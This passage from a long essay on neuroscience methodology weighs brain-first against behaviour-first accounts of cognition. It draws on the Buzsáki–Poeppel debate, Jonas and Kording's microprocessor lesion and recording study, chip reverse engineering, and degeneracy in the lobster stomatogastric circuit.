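Suppose the other cells predict 80 per cent of the firing and the rat's position predicts 75 per cent. Position then accounts for nearly all of the predictable firing. If position predicts only 40 per cent, something else is affecting the cells, perhaps a smell or the rat's past experience. Repeating this for every cell gives a score for "position" that laboratories can compare. Buzsáki hoped that researchers would gradually build a vocabulary for behaviour from terms with small errors, first in animals and then in people.

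This could have helped with theta, because it gives researchers a way to rank rival descriptions, but it doesn't supply the descriptions. A large error shows that position leaves something out, but a researcher still has to think of smell as a possible missing factor. A small error can also be ambiguous. In a straight corridor, a rat's position, the time since it set off and its distance from the food all change together, so each would produce a similar error. The experimenter has to design a different task to separate them, which is what psychologists ordinarily do.

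In a preface written for publication, Buzsáki agreed with his referees that technique alone is not enough and that observations need theories to organise them.

In *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026), Brain Inspired's rebroadcast of a 2020 podcast debate, Buzsáki tells a story that shows both what neural data can do and what they depend on. As a student, he argued at length about why an animal that has learned that a sound means food will approach the loudspeaker. The animal might be treating the loudspeaker as if it were food, or the loudspeaker might have become a new goal. He put an electrode in the hippocampus and had his answer within an hour. Theta waves occur when animals prepare for something, as when they search or approach, and not when they eat, drink or groom. The animals at the loudspeaker always showed theta, so they were not behaving as they would with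 food.

Adolfi mentions this story in *How does cognitive neuroscience make progress?* while arguing that Buzsáki still relies on the illusion that the brain can be observed without bias. Researchers could use theta to settle the question only because they had already recorded it while watching animals eat, groom and explore. But once researchers have tied a neural measure to behaviour, they can use it to correct an observer's impression, just as a calibrated thermometer can correct someone's wrong guess about the temperature of a bath.

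Buzsáki also thinks that studying brain mechanisms will show which terms to merge. Memory, planning and imagination have separate textbook chapters, but they seem to use the same brain structures and perhaps the same mechanisms. He described attention as "nothing else but gain", meaning a change in how strongly cells respond to a given input. Running faster also changes gain, perhaps through the same chemical, acetylcholine. He therefore suggested that attention is this same change in gain, which the brain has learned to produce without running.

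A shared mechanism doesn't make two functions the same. A witness in court, for example, has to know whether she remembers the car being red or imagined it. Even if the same cells produce both pictures, explaining her testimony requires distinguishing memory from imagination.

### Poeppel and Adolfi's reply

Poeppel and Adolfi agree with Buzsáki that much of the research connecting brain and behaviour is bad, but they think he is wrong to treat the words of ordinary conversation as the best psychology can offer. Words like "greed" and "volition" help people make sense of one another, but cognitive scientists break such concepts into parts before testing them.

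Their example is the understanding of speech. Linguists divide speech into syllables and phonemes, the smallest sounds that can change one word into another, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". Phonemes differ in distinctive features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate early. The evidence for these units comes from comparisons between languages, children learning to talk, people with brain damage and computational models. If some cells respond differently to "bat" and "pat", the experimenter can state exactly how the sounds differ, so it is harder for a critic to object than in the case of greed.

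The charge of circularity also does not apply to a developed model. Unlike "we remember because we have memory," which predicts nothing, Baddeley's model predicts that lists of similar-sounding words will be harder to recall.

Still, Poeppel and Adolfi have chosen one of psychology's best cases. In the podcast debate, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek cited an estimate by Russell Poldrack that about 80 per cent of today's psychological terms were already in use in 1800. Cisek asked whether the terms had lasted because they were good or because people need them to talk to each other. Poeppel answered that psychologists have been refining the concepts and may end up with a different list, which he would accept.

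Buzsáki replied that taking concepts apart without checking the parts against the brain is "just an exercise". He compared this to the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who studied how cells respond to lines and edges, hoping to eventually piece vision together from such elements. The comparison is odd, because Hubel and Wiesel were recording from the brain.

Poeppel and Adolfi also object to giving neural evidence priority. They point out that Buzsáki asks whether attention is a real entity but doesn't ask the same about the units of neuroscience. Poeppel noted that the brain's basic unit of computation may not be the single neuron but, for example, a group of seven neurons wired in a certain way. He regards the lists of parts in both psychology and neuroscience as hypotheses.

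Poeppel and Adolfi also dispute the lesson Buzsáki draws from genetics. He wrote that biologists stopped appealing to *élan vital*, a supposed life force that turns a seed into a tree, once they had discovered DNA. Poeppel and Adolfi cite Richard Dawkins's remark that biologists had inferred the main principles of genetics from outside evidence long before anyone thought seriously about the molecular structure of a gene. Biologists learned what genes were made of when they discovered the molecule, but they had looked for it partly because they already had the idea of a gene.

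Poeppel and Adolfi are right that no rule gives neural evidence priority, but it can still be decisive in a particular case, as it was between the two models of how people sort things into categories. They agree that neural findings are valuable for deciding between explanations of a capacity, and deny only that these findings are the main thing to explain.

### The implementation sandwich

Poeppel and Adolfi's most original objection is that neural-first accounts start from a psychological idea of what a mechanism does, not from neurons. These accounts then describe the cells and finish with a fuller psychological description. Poeppel and Adolfi call this the "implementation sandwich" because the description of the cells comes between two psychological ones.

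They apply it to sharp wave ripples, which Buzsáki has done much to explain. These are brief bursts in the hippocampus in which many cells fire close together during a very fast oscillation. The ripples occur mainly during rest or deep sleep, and researchers have found them in nearly every mammal.

Without referring to the mind, a physiologist can learn a good deal about ripples, including how long they last, which cells take part and in what order. But in his book *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), Buzsáki described them as "a subconscious mechanism to explore the organism's options", which searches through stored items from the past to predict possible futures. Nothing in a ripple's timing suggests options or a future. Poeppel and Adolfi conclude that hypotheses about psychology and behaviour led him to this interpretation, although they grant that he began with a detailed physiological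 description.

Suppose that during a ripple, a rat's cells fire in the same order as when it ran down a corridor an hour earlier. The recordings alone can show that the order recurred. To call it a memory of the corridor, researchers also have to know where the rat was the first time, and to say that it helps the rat plan, they have to find out, for example, whether rats choose worse routes when an experimenter interrupts their ripples.

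*The ontological status of behaviour* (2026) also argues, in general terms, that without behavioural criteria, researchers could describe neural activity in great detail and still not know what it was for, or even whether the animal had learned anything.

The sandwich is good evidence about how neuroscientists make discoveries, but it doesn't show that the psychology has to stay the same. A researcher may begin with "memory" and end with a category that covers both remembering and planning, which is the kind of change Buzsáki wants. In the podcast debate he accepted that every experimenter starts with preconceptions, and he denied ever wanting to build up cognition from its elements. He still held that researchers should go by brain mechanisms when these conflict with inherited terms, and Poeppel still disagreed.

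John Krakauer, first author on the behaviour-first paper, sent the podcast a harder challenge. Buzsáki had written that people had to imagine tools before they could start making them, and Krakauer asked him to restate this in terms of neurons and circuits, without words such as "imagine" or "thought". Buzsáki didn't try. He said he agreed that behaviour was important, and added that no one can take a complex system apart and reassemble it without understanding its higher-level rules. For now, then, his own theory depends on the vocabulary he distrusts, though someone may yet translate the sentence.

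Buzsáki doesn't seem to have changed his position since. In Stimulating Brains' *#76*, a podcast interview, he says that a thought is a deferred action and that the brain does not represent the world. He adds that how researchers pose a question almost guarantees how they will interpret their findings, a point Poeppel and Adolfi could cite in their own support. Buzsáki (2026), in *Brain Rhythms Form the Brain's Internal Language*, introduces certain rhythms to young readers as the ones that will help them remember the article. This is the sandwich again, although it would be odd to explain rhythms to children in any other way. There is no sign that Poeppel or Adolfi has changed his mind either.

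### Matching the units of two fields

If neither field has priority, researchers have to work out how the units of one relate to the units of the other. Poeppel and Adolfi describe two obstacles.

One problem is that linguistics and neuroscience describe language at different levels of detail. Linguists distinguish dozens of phonemes and the features that make them up, while a brain scan may show only that a region is more active during speech than during noise. A study of a single synapse is much too detailed to match the linguists' categories. This is a practical difficulty that better instruments and more detailed theories can reduce.

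The other obstacle, which they call ontological incommensurability, might remain even with perfect instruments. A linguist's basic units include phonemes, syllables and the operation of joining two items into one, while a neurobiologist's include dendrites, cells, columns of cells and rhythms. None of the neurobiologist's units is obviously the same as a phoneme. Someone with a complete recording of a listener's brain would still need a reason to count one pattern rather than another as hearing a "b".

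Poeppel breaks language down until he reaches an operation that a circuit could plausibly perform. Speech reaches the ear as a more or less continuous sound, and the listener has to divide it into pieces. Groups of neurons become more and less excitable in regular cycles. If these cycles line up with the speech, they could divide it into pieces, some about as long as a syllable and some shorter.

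Poeppel and Buzsáki both like this hypothesis, and each sees it as support for his own view. Buzsáki notes that he and others worked out the system of brain rhythms without thinking about language. Poeppel replies that the rhythms came to explain something only because language researchers already knew that listeners had to divide up speech. Both accounts seem accurate, so the hypothesis is a better example of the integrating position than of either man's preferred starting point.

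Some researchers think brain rhythms are merely a by-product. When Buzsáki asked what else could convince them, Poeppel cited behavioural experiments by Oded Ghitza. Listeners stopped understanding speech when Ghitza removed the cues that help divide it up, and they understood it again when he put back some rhythm. This shows that rhythm in the sound matters to listeners. It fits the hypothesis that brain rhythms divide up speech, but doesn't establish it.

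The syllable may also turn out to be an easier case than the phoneme. A rhythm could explain how listeners find the boundaries of "bat" without explaining how they tell it from "pat". Poeppel and Adolfi address the second problem by citing recordings in which brain activity reflects distinctive features. If neuroscientists found activity that followed features but never whole phonemes, linguists might have to reconsider how basic the phoneme is. Poeppel and Adolfi expect both linguists and neuroscientists to make adjustments like this. They compare the situation to chemistry and physics around 1900, when physicists had to change their concepts before the two sciences could be unified.

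### Replacing mental categories with natural behaviour

Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing neuroscience*, argue against organising research around terms such as perception, attention, memory and emotion, which they call "epistemically sterile". They argue from anatomy that separate mental functions would require a brain with fairly separate parts, and that vertebrate brains don't have such parts.

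Pessoa and colleagues' main example is the amygdala, often thought of as the brain's fear centre. One part of it develops from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex and connects with every major division of that tissue, including areas for smell, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. They conclude that it takes part in many functions that cross the usual boundaries between emotion, cognition and action. They trace the idea of a separate emotional brain partly to the anatomist Ludwig Edinger, who proposed in 1896 that evolution had added new parts, with new functions, on top of old ones that stayed the same.

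The anatomy is good evidence against a fear centre, but weaker evidence against fear or attention as categories. A spreadsheet and a web browser use the same processor and memory chips but are different programs. Two mental functions could likewise differ in what they do while sharing most of their circuits.

Pessoa and colleagues would study complex behaviour in natural conditions instead of starting from mental categories. They describe an animal that keeps grazing although it has seen a cheetah. The animal is very hungry and has a clear route to safety. The cheetah is alone and isn't approaching, and in the past cheetahs have been more dangerous to the animal when they attacked from hiding. A conventional laboratory might study attention and decision-making in separate experiments. Because each factor changes the effect of the others, Pessoa and colleagues want to follow the whole encounter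 and record how circuits across the brain change during it. They think the same behaviour may involve different circuits on different occasions, and one circuit may take part in many behaviours.

Part of the reply to Buzsáki doesn't apply to this proposal. Pessoa and colleagues openly start with what animals do, so they can't be accused of assuming function without saying so. They also avoid the circularity of using attention to explain attention, because running from a cheetah is clearly the behavior they want to explain, not the mechanism.

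But the description of the encounter still uses psychological terms. The animal's assessment of risk depends on "prior experience", and its circuits combine hunger and prior learning with simulations of future scenarios. These concepts are close to motivation, memory and imagination. "Attention" is redescribed as a family of selection mechanisms, which is more precise but still names a function.

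It is hard to see how neuroscientists could do without psychological terms. Suppose two animals are the same distance from the same cheetah, and only the one that has survived an ambush runs. Explaining the difference requires something that animal has retained, since the scene and the cheetah's movements are the same for both. Whatever we call it, that is a psychological construct. The proposal therefore gives good reasons for revising psychology's categories, but it doesn't show that neuroscientists can manage without any.

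It also suits natural behaviours with a long evolutionary history, such as escaping from predators, better than behaviours such as dialling a telephone number. Adolfi suspects that some of the wider disagreement arises because scientists have different subjects in mind, such as human language or rats in a maze.

In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, Cisek (2019) offers a way to choose new categories. He starts with the simple feedback control that early animals used to deal with their surroundings, then adds distinctions in the order in which evolution elaborated the brain. This gives researchers a source of concepts other than introspection, though they would still have to work out what each change allowed an animal to do.

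### The limits of human understanding

Another argument for psychological vocabulary comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. In *Neurological reality of human thought and decision making; implications for rationalism*, the writer complained that people describe thinking as a series of steps, although the brain is a massively parallel system in which many parts work at once. A commenter replied that people can understand a theory of such a system only if it is abstract. Economists and sociologists describe groups without following every individual, and psychologists do something similar with neurons.

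This is a sound reason to expect that any explanation people can use will leave out most of the neurons. It doesn't apply to prediction, since a computer could forecast behaviour from billions of measurements that nobody understood. It also doesn't show that the abstract terms must be psychological. Theta and gain are abstractions too. Theta, for example, summarises the activity of many cells.

The original poster answered that an abstraction can also mislead. In the poster's example, two people in a car pull the steering wheel in opposite directions to avoid a lamp post and drive straight into it. An observer who treated them as a single driver might conclude that the driver had foolishly chosen a compromise, when neither person chose to hit the lamp post. The poster suspected that many bad decisions by a single person happen in the same way. But "two people pulling in opposite directions"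 is also an abstract description, and it includes what each of them wants. The example supports a better psychological model, with two competing processes instead of one.

Eronen and Bringmann give a more careful version of the argument from complexity. They argue that scientists need higher-level variables that capture stable features of a complex system, and that theorists should start from psychology and behaviour to find them. Stability is a demanding requirement. Temperature meets it because different thermometers agree, but a person's digit span can change with the scoring rule.

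## Neuroscience's methods tried on a microprocessor

Arguments over how to interpret brain recordings are hard to settle because nobody can look up the right answer. A researcher who thinks theta waves are related to planning has no blueprint of the hippocampus to check. But researchers can test their methods on a system whose design is known, such as a microprocessor.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) tested biologists' methods in a thought experiment. He studied programmed cell death, and was puzzled that the more facts biologists learned about a process, the less they seemed to understand it. His former mathematics teacher had recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. So he imagined biologists trying to fix a broken transistor radio, which had about a hundred parts, knowing only that it was a box meant to play music.

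His biologists buy many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. They remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and see which ones break. Removing one wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable rod, which they name the Most Important Component. Another laboratory finds that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object instead, and the two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs. The rod and the graphite object are both aerials, and the switch changes the waveband.

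Lazebnik granted that the biologists could replace a part that had visibly burnt out, but they would be stuck if several parts were out of tune, because tuning affects neither how the parts look nor how they connect. A repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Circuit diagrams have standard symbols and exact quantities, and they let an engineer spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. But notation is only part of the engineer's advantage. Before opening the radio, engineers have already learned terms like "amplifier" that describe what a group of parts does.

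### The chip and what it would mean to understand it

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real version of the thought experiment. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor that ran the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, Atari's games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The group then built a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain, its wiring as a connectome and the three games as behaviours.

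The simulation shows that everything the chip does can be predicted from its wiring and the rule that each transistor follows, without any description of what a game or even addition is. This was possible because all the transistors follow one known rule. Neurons vary far more, and a map of their connections leaves out most of what determines how each one responds.

Understanding the 6502 is different from predicting its behaviour, and computer science undergraduates learn a standard account of what understanding it would involve. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. Suppose the instruction is to add a number to the one in the accumulator. The accumulator is a register, a small store inside the chip that holds eight binary digits. The decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the right circuits, the arithmetic logic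 unit adds the two numbers, and the result goes back into the accumulator. A later instruction may copy it to memory.

The arithmetic unit contains a row of one-bit adders. Each adds two binary digits and a carry to produce one digit of the answer and a new carry. The adders consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this description.

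### Wiring and lesions

They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm they had developed for connectomes to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by how they were connected. One type held a digit until the next tick of the chip's clock. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled whether the registers took in data from a shared set of wires or sent it out.

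These distinctions are real, so the analysis did better than the study's reputation suggests. But the algorithm doesn't name the groups it produces, and Jonas and Kording could call one "inverters" because they already knew what inverters were. It also found several types of transistor in a chip that has only one physical type. The groups reflect a transistor's position in the circuit, so a biologist who took them for different kinds of cell would be wrong.

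Next came the lesions. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game got far enough to draw its first picture. They report that 1,565 of the 3,510 transistors made no difference and that 1,560 stopped all three games, which leaves 385 that stopped some games and not others. (Their separate counts are 200 that stopped two games and 186 that stopped one, which makes 386, so one of the figures is off by one.)

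Damaging some of the chip's transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, and damaging others stopped only Space Invaders. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients. When one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, they often take it as strong evidence that the brain handles A and B separately. But no part of the chip is devoted to either game. The games are programs stored outside the processor, and the transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that any program can use. Perhaps Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up and the other two games tested don't. A fourth game that used the instruction would also fail, so the transistors involved would not be specific to Donkey Kong.

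In the version they posted in May 2016, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might conclude such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published version they changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can establish, though it holds only for the three games they tried.

The counts also depend on details of the procedure. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on rather than removing it. An inverter whose transistor is stuck on always outputs 0, while one whose transistor is missing would always output 1, so removing transistors might well have broken a different set of games. Because the test ended with the first picture, some of the 1,565 apparently useless transistors may matter later, such as when a player scores a point. Brain lesions raise the same difficulties. A scar that makes cells fire too much is different from one that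 silences them, and a patient may pass every test in the clinic and then get lost on the way home.

### Recordings of activity

The remaining methods used recordings. Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" each time a transistor switched from off to on, and the results looked surprisingly like neurons firing.

A tuning curve shows how a cell's firing rate varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording plotted the rate of spikes against the brightness of the most recent dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a peak at one brightness. The researchers knew from the chip's design that none of the five examples they published was directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arises because the chip does different work at different stages of a game, and the screen's brightness also varies between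 stages. If a bright title screen appears while the program is copying data, every transistor involved in copying will seem tuned to bright dots.

This test was harsher than many real neuroscience experiments. Physiologists measuring how a cell in the visual cortex responds to lines choose the lines and can show them in random order, which breaks accidental links with whatever else the animal is doing. The brightness of the screen, by contrast, was part of the chip's output, and no one controlled it. The result is therefore a better warning about recordings from freely moving animals, or about cells that seem tuned to an animal's own movements, than about classic experiments on vision. But even a well-controlled tuning curve doesn't show whether a cell computes the feature or only receives the result from cells that do.

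Jonas and Kording then looked at how 64 transistors fired together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but the number firing at the same moment did not follow the pattern that independent transistors would produce. Both can be true because 64 transistors form 2,016 pairs, and many tiny dependencies can add up. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. The chip's parts interact in a very simple way yet produced very similar statistics, so the statistics are a poor guide to how the parts of a system interact.

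Averaging the activity over small areas of the chip gave something like a local field potential, the combined signal that an electrode picks up from many nearby neurons. Different areas had different rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some researchers treat this pattern as a sign that a system has organised itself into a critical state, though nobody thinks this about the 6502. Jonas and Kording regard the particular frequencies and their locations as by-products of the computation.

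The chip does have one rhythm that matters, the clock that keeps its parts in step, so this result doesn't show that brain rhythms are by-products too. A system can have both kinds of rhythm, and a researcher can't tell which kind one is just by finding a peak at some frequency.

They also tried Granger causality, which neuroscientists use to work out which brain regions influence which. It compares two predictions of the activity in a region Y, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another region, X:

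Y now = weighted sum of Y's past + error₁

Y now = weighted sum of Y's past + weighted sum of X's past + error₂

strength of X → Y = ln(variance of error₁ ÷ variance of error₂)

If X's past does not help predict Y, the two errors have equal variance and the strength is ln 1 = 0. If it halves the variance of the error, the strength is ln 2, or about 0.69. Despite the name, this measures prediction, not causation. If an unrecorded circuit sends a pulse to X and, slightly later, to Y, X will help predict Y even though nothing passes between them. Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other recorded regions into account, which removes some false links but not those caused by an unrecorded source.

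The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits (which record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero) and that the registers influence the accumulator. It also found a false link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Interpreting these mixed results depended heavily on already knowing the function of the circuit at each recording site. Without the chip's design, a researcher would have had only inferred influences among five patches of silicon with unknown functions.

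For the last analysis, Jonas and Kording applied dimensionality reduction to the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. This method finds a few patterns that, mixed in different proportions, approximately reproduce the activity of every transistor. They chose six patterns because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the clock. Another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

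This was the most successful of the recording methods because it picked up clock and memory signals, which are real and important features of the design. But these signals reveal little about how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, and Jonas and Kording recognised them by checking against a list. In the preprint they added that such global signals would probably have shown up in much cruder recordings.

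### Whether the test was fair

Neuroscientists were divided over the paper. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some people told him they had thought of the same idea years before, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field believed but hadn't said. Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading".

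Sejnowski pointed out that brains, unlike chips, are variable and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Both differences are real, but they should make the brain harder to study. A lesion may have no visible effect because another circuit has compensated, and noise hides patterns. Jonas and Kording had chosen a case that was easy in most respects, because the chip had one type of part and no randomness, and they had complete access to it. An approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, as Lazebnik had argued about radios.

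His argument about software was stronger. A 6502 is the same whichever program it runs, so it could not have a Donkey Kong transistor. Learning, however, changes the connections of a brain, so someone who has played Donkey Kong for years could in principle have cells that matter for that skill and little else. Evolution may also have produced circuits specialised for particular tasks, such as spotting an angry face. A lesion that affects only one ability is therefore better evidence of specialisation in a brain than in a general-purpose processor, but the chip example shows that researchers still have to establish the specialisation by other means.

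Brains may also be more modular than the chip, with neighbouring cells more likely to have the same function. Jonas and Kording accepted that this would make tuning curves more useful, but suspected that the modularity was partly an illusion, since cells within a single brain area often respond very differently when studied closely. Another objection is that neurologists mostly study damage to whole regions, while Jonas and Kording destroyed single switches. They agreed that removing an entire graphics chip might show roughly what it was for. Larger lesions inside the processor would probably have helped less. Without its arithmetic unit, the processor would presumably run none of the games, and that failure would reveal little about what the unit does.

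Nobody was playing the games during the recordings, because the simulation was too slow and had no working joystick. The "behaviour" was ten seconds of each game starting up by itself. Krakauer and colleagues call this a fragment of activity and think it unlikely to lead to understanding, however good the analysis. In their view, recording a complete game with a real player would not have helped either, because the researchers had no hypothesis about behaviour to test and so could not choose among the endless patterns in the data. They suggest that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game. She would note where the figures appear on the screen, how the score changes and what happens when the player moves the joystick, and only then ask how the chip meets these requirements.

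Defending neuroscience's methods this way means conceding the main point, that the recordings and lesions could not reveal the design by themselves. On this view, they are useful once someone has worked out what to look for. Krakauer still holds this view. In a 2026 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 339*), he describes recording from neurons without an account of the behaviour as a blind search.

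But the engineer's approach also has a gap, because studying Donkey Kong closely would tell her a lot about the program, including that something must keep track of the barrels and detect when one hits the player, but very little about the processor. The first arcade version of Pong had no processor, only circuits wired to play that one game, and nobody could have learned this from watching the ball. A processor that fetches, decodes and carries out instructions can run any program, but playing one game wouldn't reveal that design, and the engineer would think of it because she had studied computers.

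Jonas and Kording came close to this point. They wrote that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have searched for one, and that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum. Repeating one sum is the chip's equivalent of a well-designed psychological task, and it also requires the experimenter to suspect beforehand that the chip can add.

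The study is open to fair criticism. Medical Xpress (2017) notes that Jonas and Kording did not try every available method. They also ran each analysis roughly once, without using the result of one to design the next, as a laboratory would over several years. Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing quoted by Communications of the ACM, said that a small group's failure doesn't mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. He agreed, however, that data are necessary but not sufficient, which he said is why theorists look for principles that predict how a circuit should be organised.

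Jonas and Kording also judged by eye how far each method fell short. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard, under which a researcher understands a circuit to the extent that they can summarise its computation faithfully and briefly. A complete simulation fails this test because it is as complicated as the circuit.

### How engineers recover a chip's design

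Some people's job is to work out what unfamiliar chips do, often to check for stolen designs or hidden malicious circuits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of this research, describes how they get from a list of gates and connections to an account of the design. They divide the circuit into parts, identify the modules, recover the algorithms and then make sense of the whole.

One older technique searches a circuit's wiring for repeated pieces. A circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers contains nearly the same small circuit eight times, so software can find these copies and join them into a candidate module. *AppGNN* (2022) describes how the software then identifies the candidate by comparing it with a "golden" library of known components, using formal verification to prove that two circuits give the same output for every possible input.

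Newer methods use machine learning instead of the library. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) reviews GNN-RE, a neural network that learns from circuits in which someone has already labelled the gates. In a new circuit, it uses each gate's type and neighbours to predict whether the gate belongs to an adder, a multiplier or something else, and it is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

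Finding the control circuits is a separate task, and for a processor perhaps the more important one. *ReIGNN* (2021) trains a network to tell registers that hold data from those that record which step the circuit has reached. Once engineers have found the step registers, they can work out which step follows which, the sort of description missing from Jonas and Kording's results. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) does the same for circuits with millions of gates, far more than the 6502 has.

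These results count against a strong version of the behaviour-first position. The engineers' software recovers much of the chip's function from its wiring, without recordings of the chip in action or observations of anyone playing a game. But the software is also supplied with the exact function of each gate, and with a library or a set of labelled examples showing what adders look like. So it recovers function from structure alone only in a weak sense, because the categories of function were supplied in advance. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for the cortex, such as a labelled example of a circuit for holding a telephone number in mind.

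*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge on a real nervous system, applying engineering methods to the circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. The author simplified the wiring to its effective structure, then used a computer to search for connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a ring of cells in which a single patch of activity moves around like a compass needle. The search found such strengths, so the wiring can work as one. But the author already knew that the circuit tracked direction, and chose the ring attractor as the target.

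### From one chip to brains

Two inferences that some neuroscientists make fail in the 6502. One is that a cell tuned to brightness must help to process brightness, and the other is that a part only one task needs must be specialised for that task. A single counterexample is enough to show that neither inference is safe without further evidence, but experiments on a chip cannot show how often they fail in brains. An inference that sometimes fails can still be useful, though judging how far to trust it requires some knowledge of the system being studied.

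Jonas and Kording hope that chips can be used to screen methods, on the grounds that a good way of understanding the brain should also work on a simple processor. This is reasonable for general-purpose statistics such as Granger causality, but less so for methods that depend on learning having shaped each circuit for its task. Such a method could fail on a chip and still work on a brain.

Success on a chip would also be hard to interpret. Engineers can recover adders and registers partly because other engineers put them there. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy like the chip's would describe it. A method good at finding tidy human designs might seem to find them in a brain even if none exist there. Researchers would learn more by also testing their methods on systems they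 can observe completely but that nobody designed part by part, such as artificial neural networks.

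## Small nervous systems in which every cell is known

Some animals have so few neurons that researchers can name every one. Their nervous systems evolved to do particular jobs, so they are a fairer test of how much researchers can learn from neural data than a microprocessor is.

### Thirty neurons and a stomach

Crabs and lobsters grind their food with teeth inside the stomach. A cluster of about 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the stomach muscles. Some of the neurons control the gastric mill, which contains the teeth, and others produce the pyloric rhythm, which repeatedly narrows and widens the passage to the intestine.

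The pyloric rhythm has three phases. Pacemaker cells fire a burst that silences two other kinds of cell, LP and PY. As the inhibition wears off, those cells rebound and fire, first LP and then PY. LP recovers sooner because the pacemaker inhibits it mainly through a fast synapse and inhibits PY mainly through a slow one. The pacemaker fires again roughly a second and a half after its first burst. This explanation uses no psychological terms, and adding them would not seem to improve it.

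Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely a lobster has to set its synapses and cells to produce this rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model cells (a pacemaker, an LP and a PY) with seven synapses between them. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six, from no effect to overwhelming. The pacemaker and LP came in five versions each and PY in six, with different mixtures of ion channels in their membranes. The number of possible circuits was therefore

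5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000

and they simulated all of them, which took several months.

In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20 per cent, the bursts came in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if it fell within the lobsters' normal range on 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

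The circuits that passed had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was almost always weak, as it is in the real circuit. Even among 633 circuits that matched one rhythm to within 10 per cent on every measurement, most synapses varied over the whole range. Different circuits or settings can produce the same output, which biologists call degeneracy. This resembles philosophers' idea of multiple realizability, but it occurs within one small circuit.

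Someone with a perfect recording of the rhythm could therefore infer little about the settings except that the synapse from LP to PY is weak and roughly how fast the pacemaker cycles on its own. A wiring diagram, which shows the synapses but not the cells' ion channels, is not enough to infer the rhythm either. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses whose outputs are very different because their cells have different ion channels. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of 100 versions of the same model, found that the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels.

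Degeneracy also makes averages unreliable. Physiologists often build a standard model of a cell by averaging measurements from many animals. Suppose a cell works as long as it has few channels of at least one of two types. One animal's cell has 1 of the first type and 9 of the second, another's has 9 and 1, and both work. The average cell has 5 of each and doesn't work. *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model* (2002) reports a case like this. The modellers averaged many settings that each made a simulated neuron fire one spike per burst, and the neuron with the average settings fired three.

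Simulations can't establish that real lobsters differ this much, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is the right tool for finding out. A real circuit must also work in the cold, after injury and when exposed to many chemicals, and a model circuit that passes one test may fail others. But when modellers also required the model circuits to respond correctly to simulated dopamine, those that passed still differed widely in some settings. Physiologists have also found that the density of a given channel in the same identified neuron varies severalfold between animals. So real circuits do vary considerably, though perhaps less than the models.

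### One circuit and several behaviours

The same circuit can also produce different outputs at different times when chemicals called neuromodulators change how its neurons respond to their other inputs. Neuromodulators include dopamine, serotonin and many short proteins called neuropeptides. They often drift through the fluid around the cells, so they can affect neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them.

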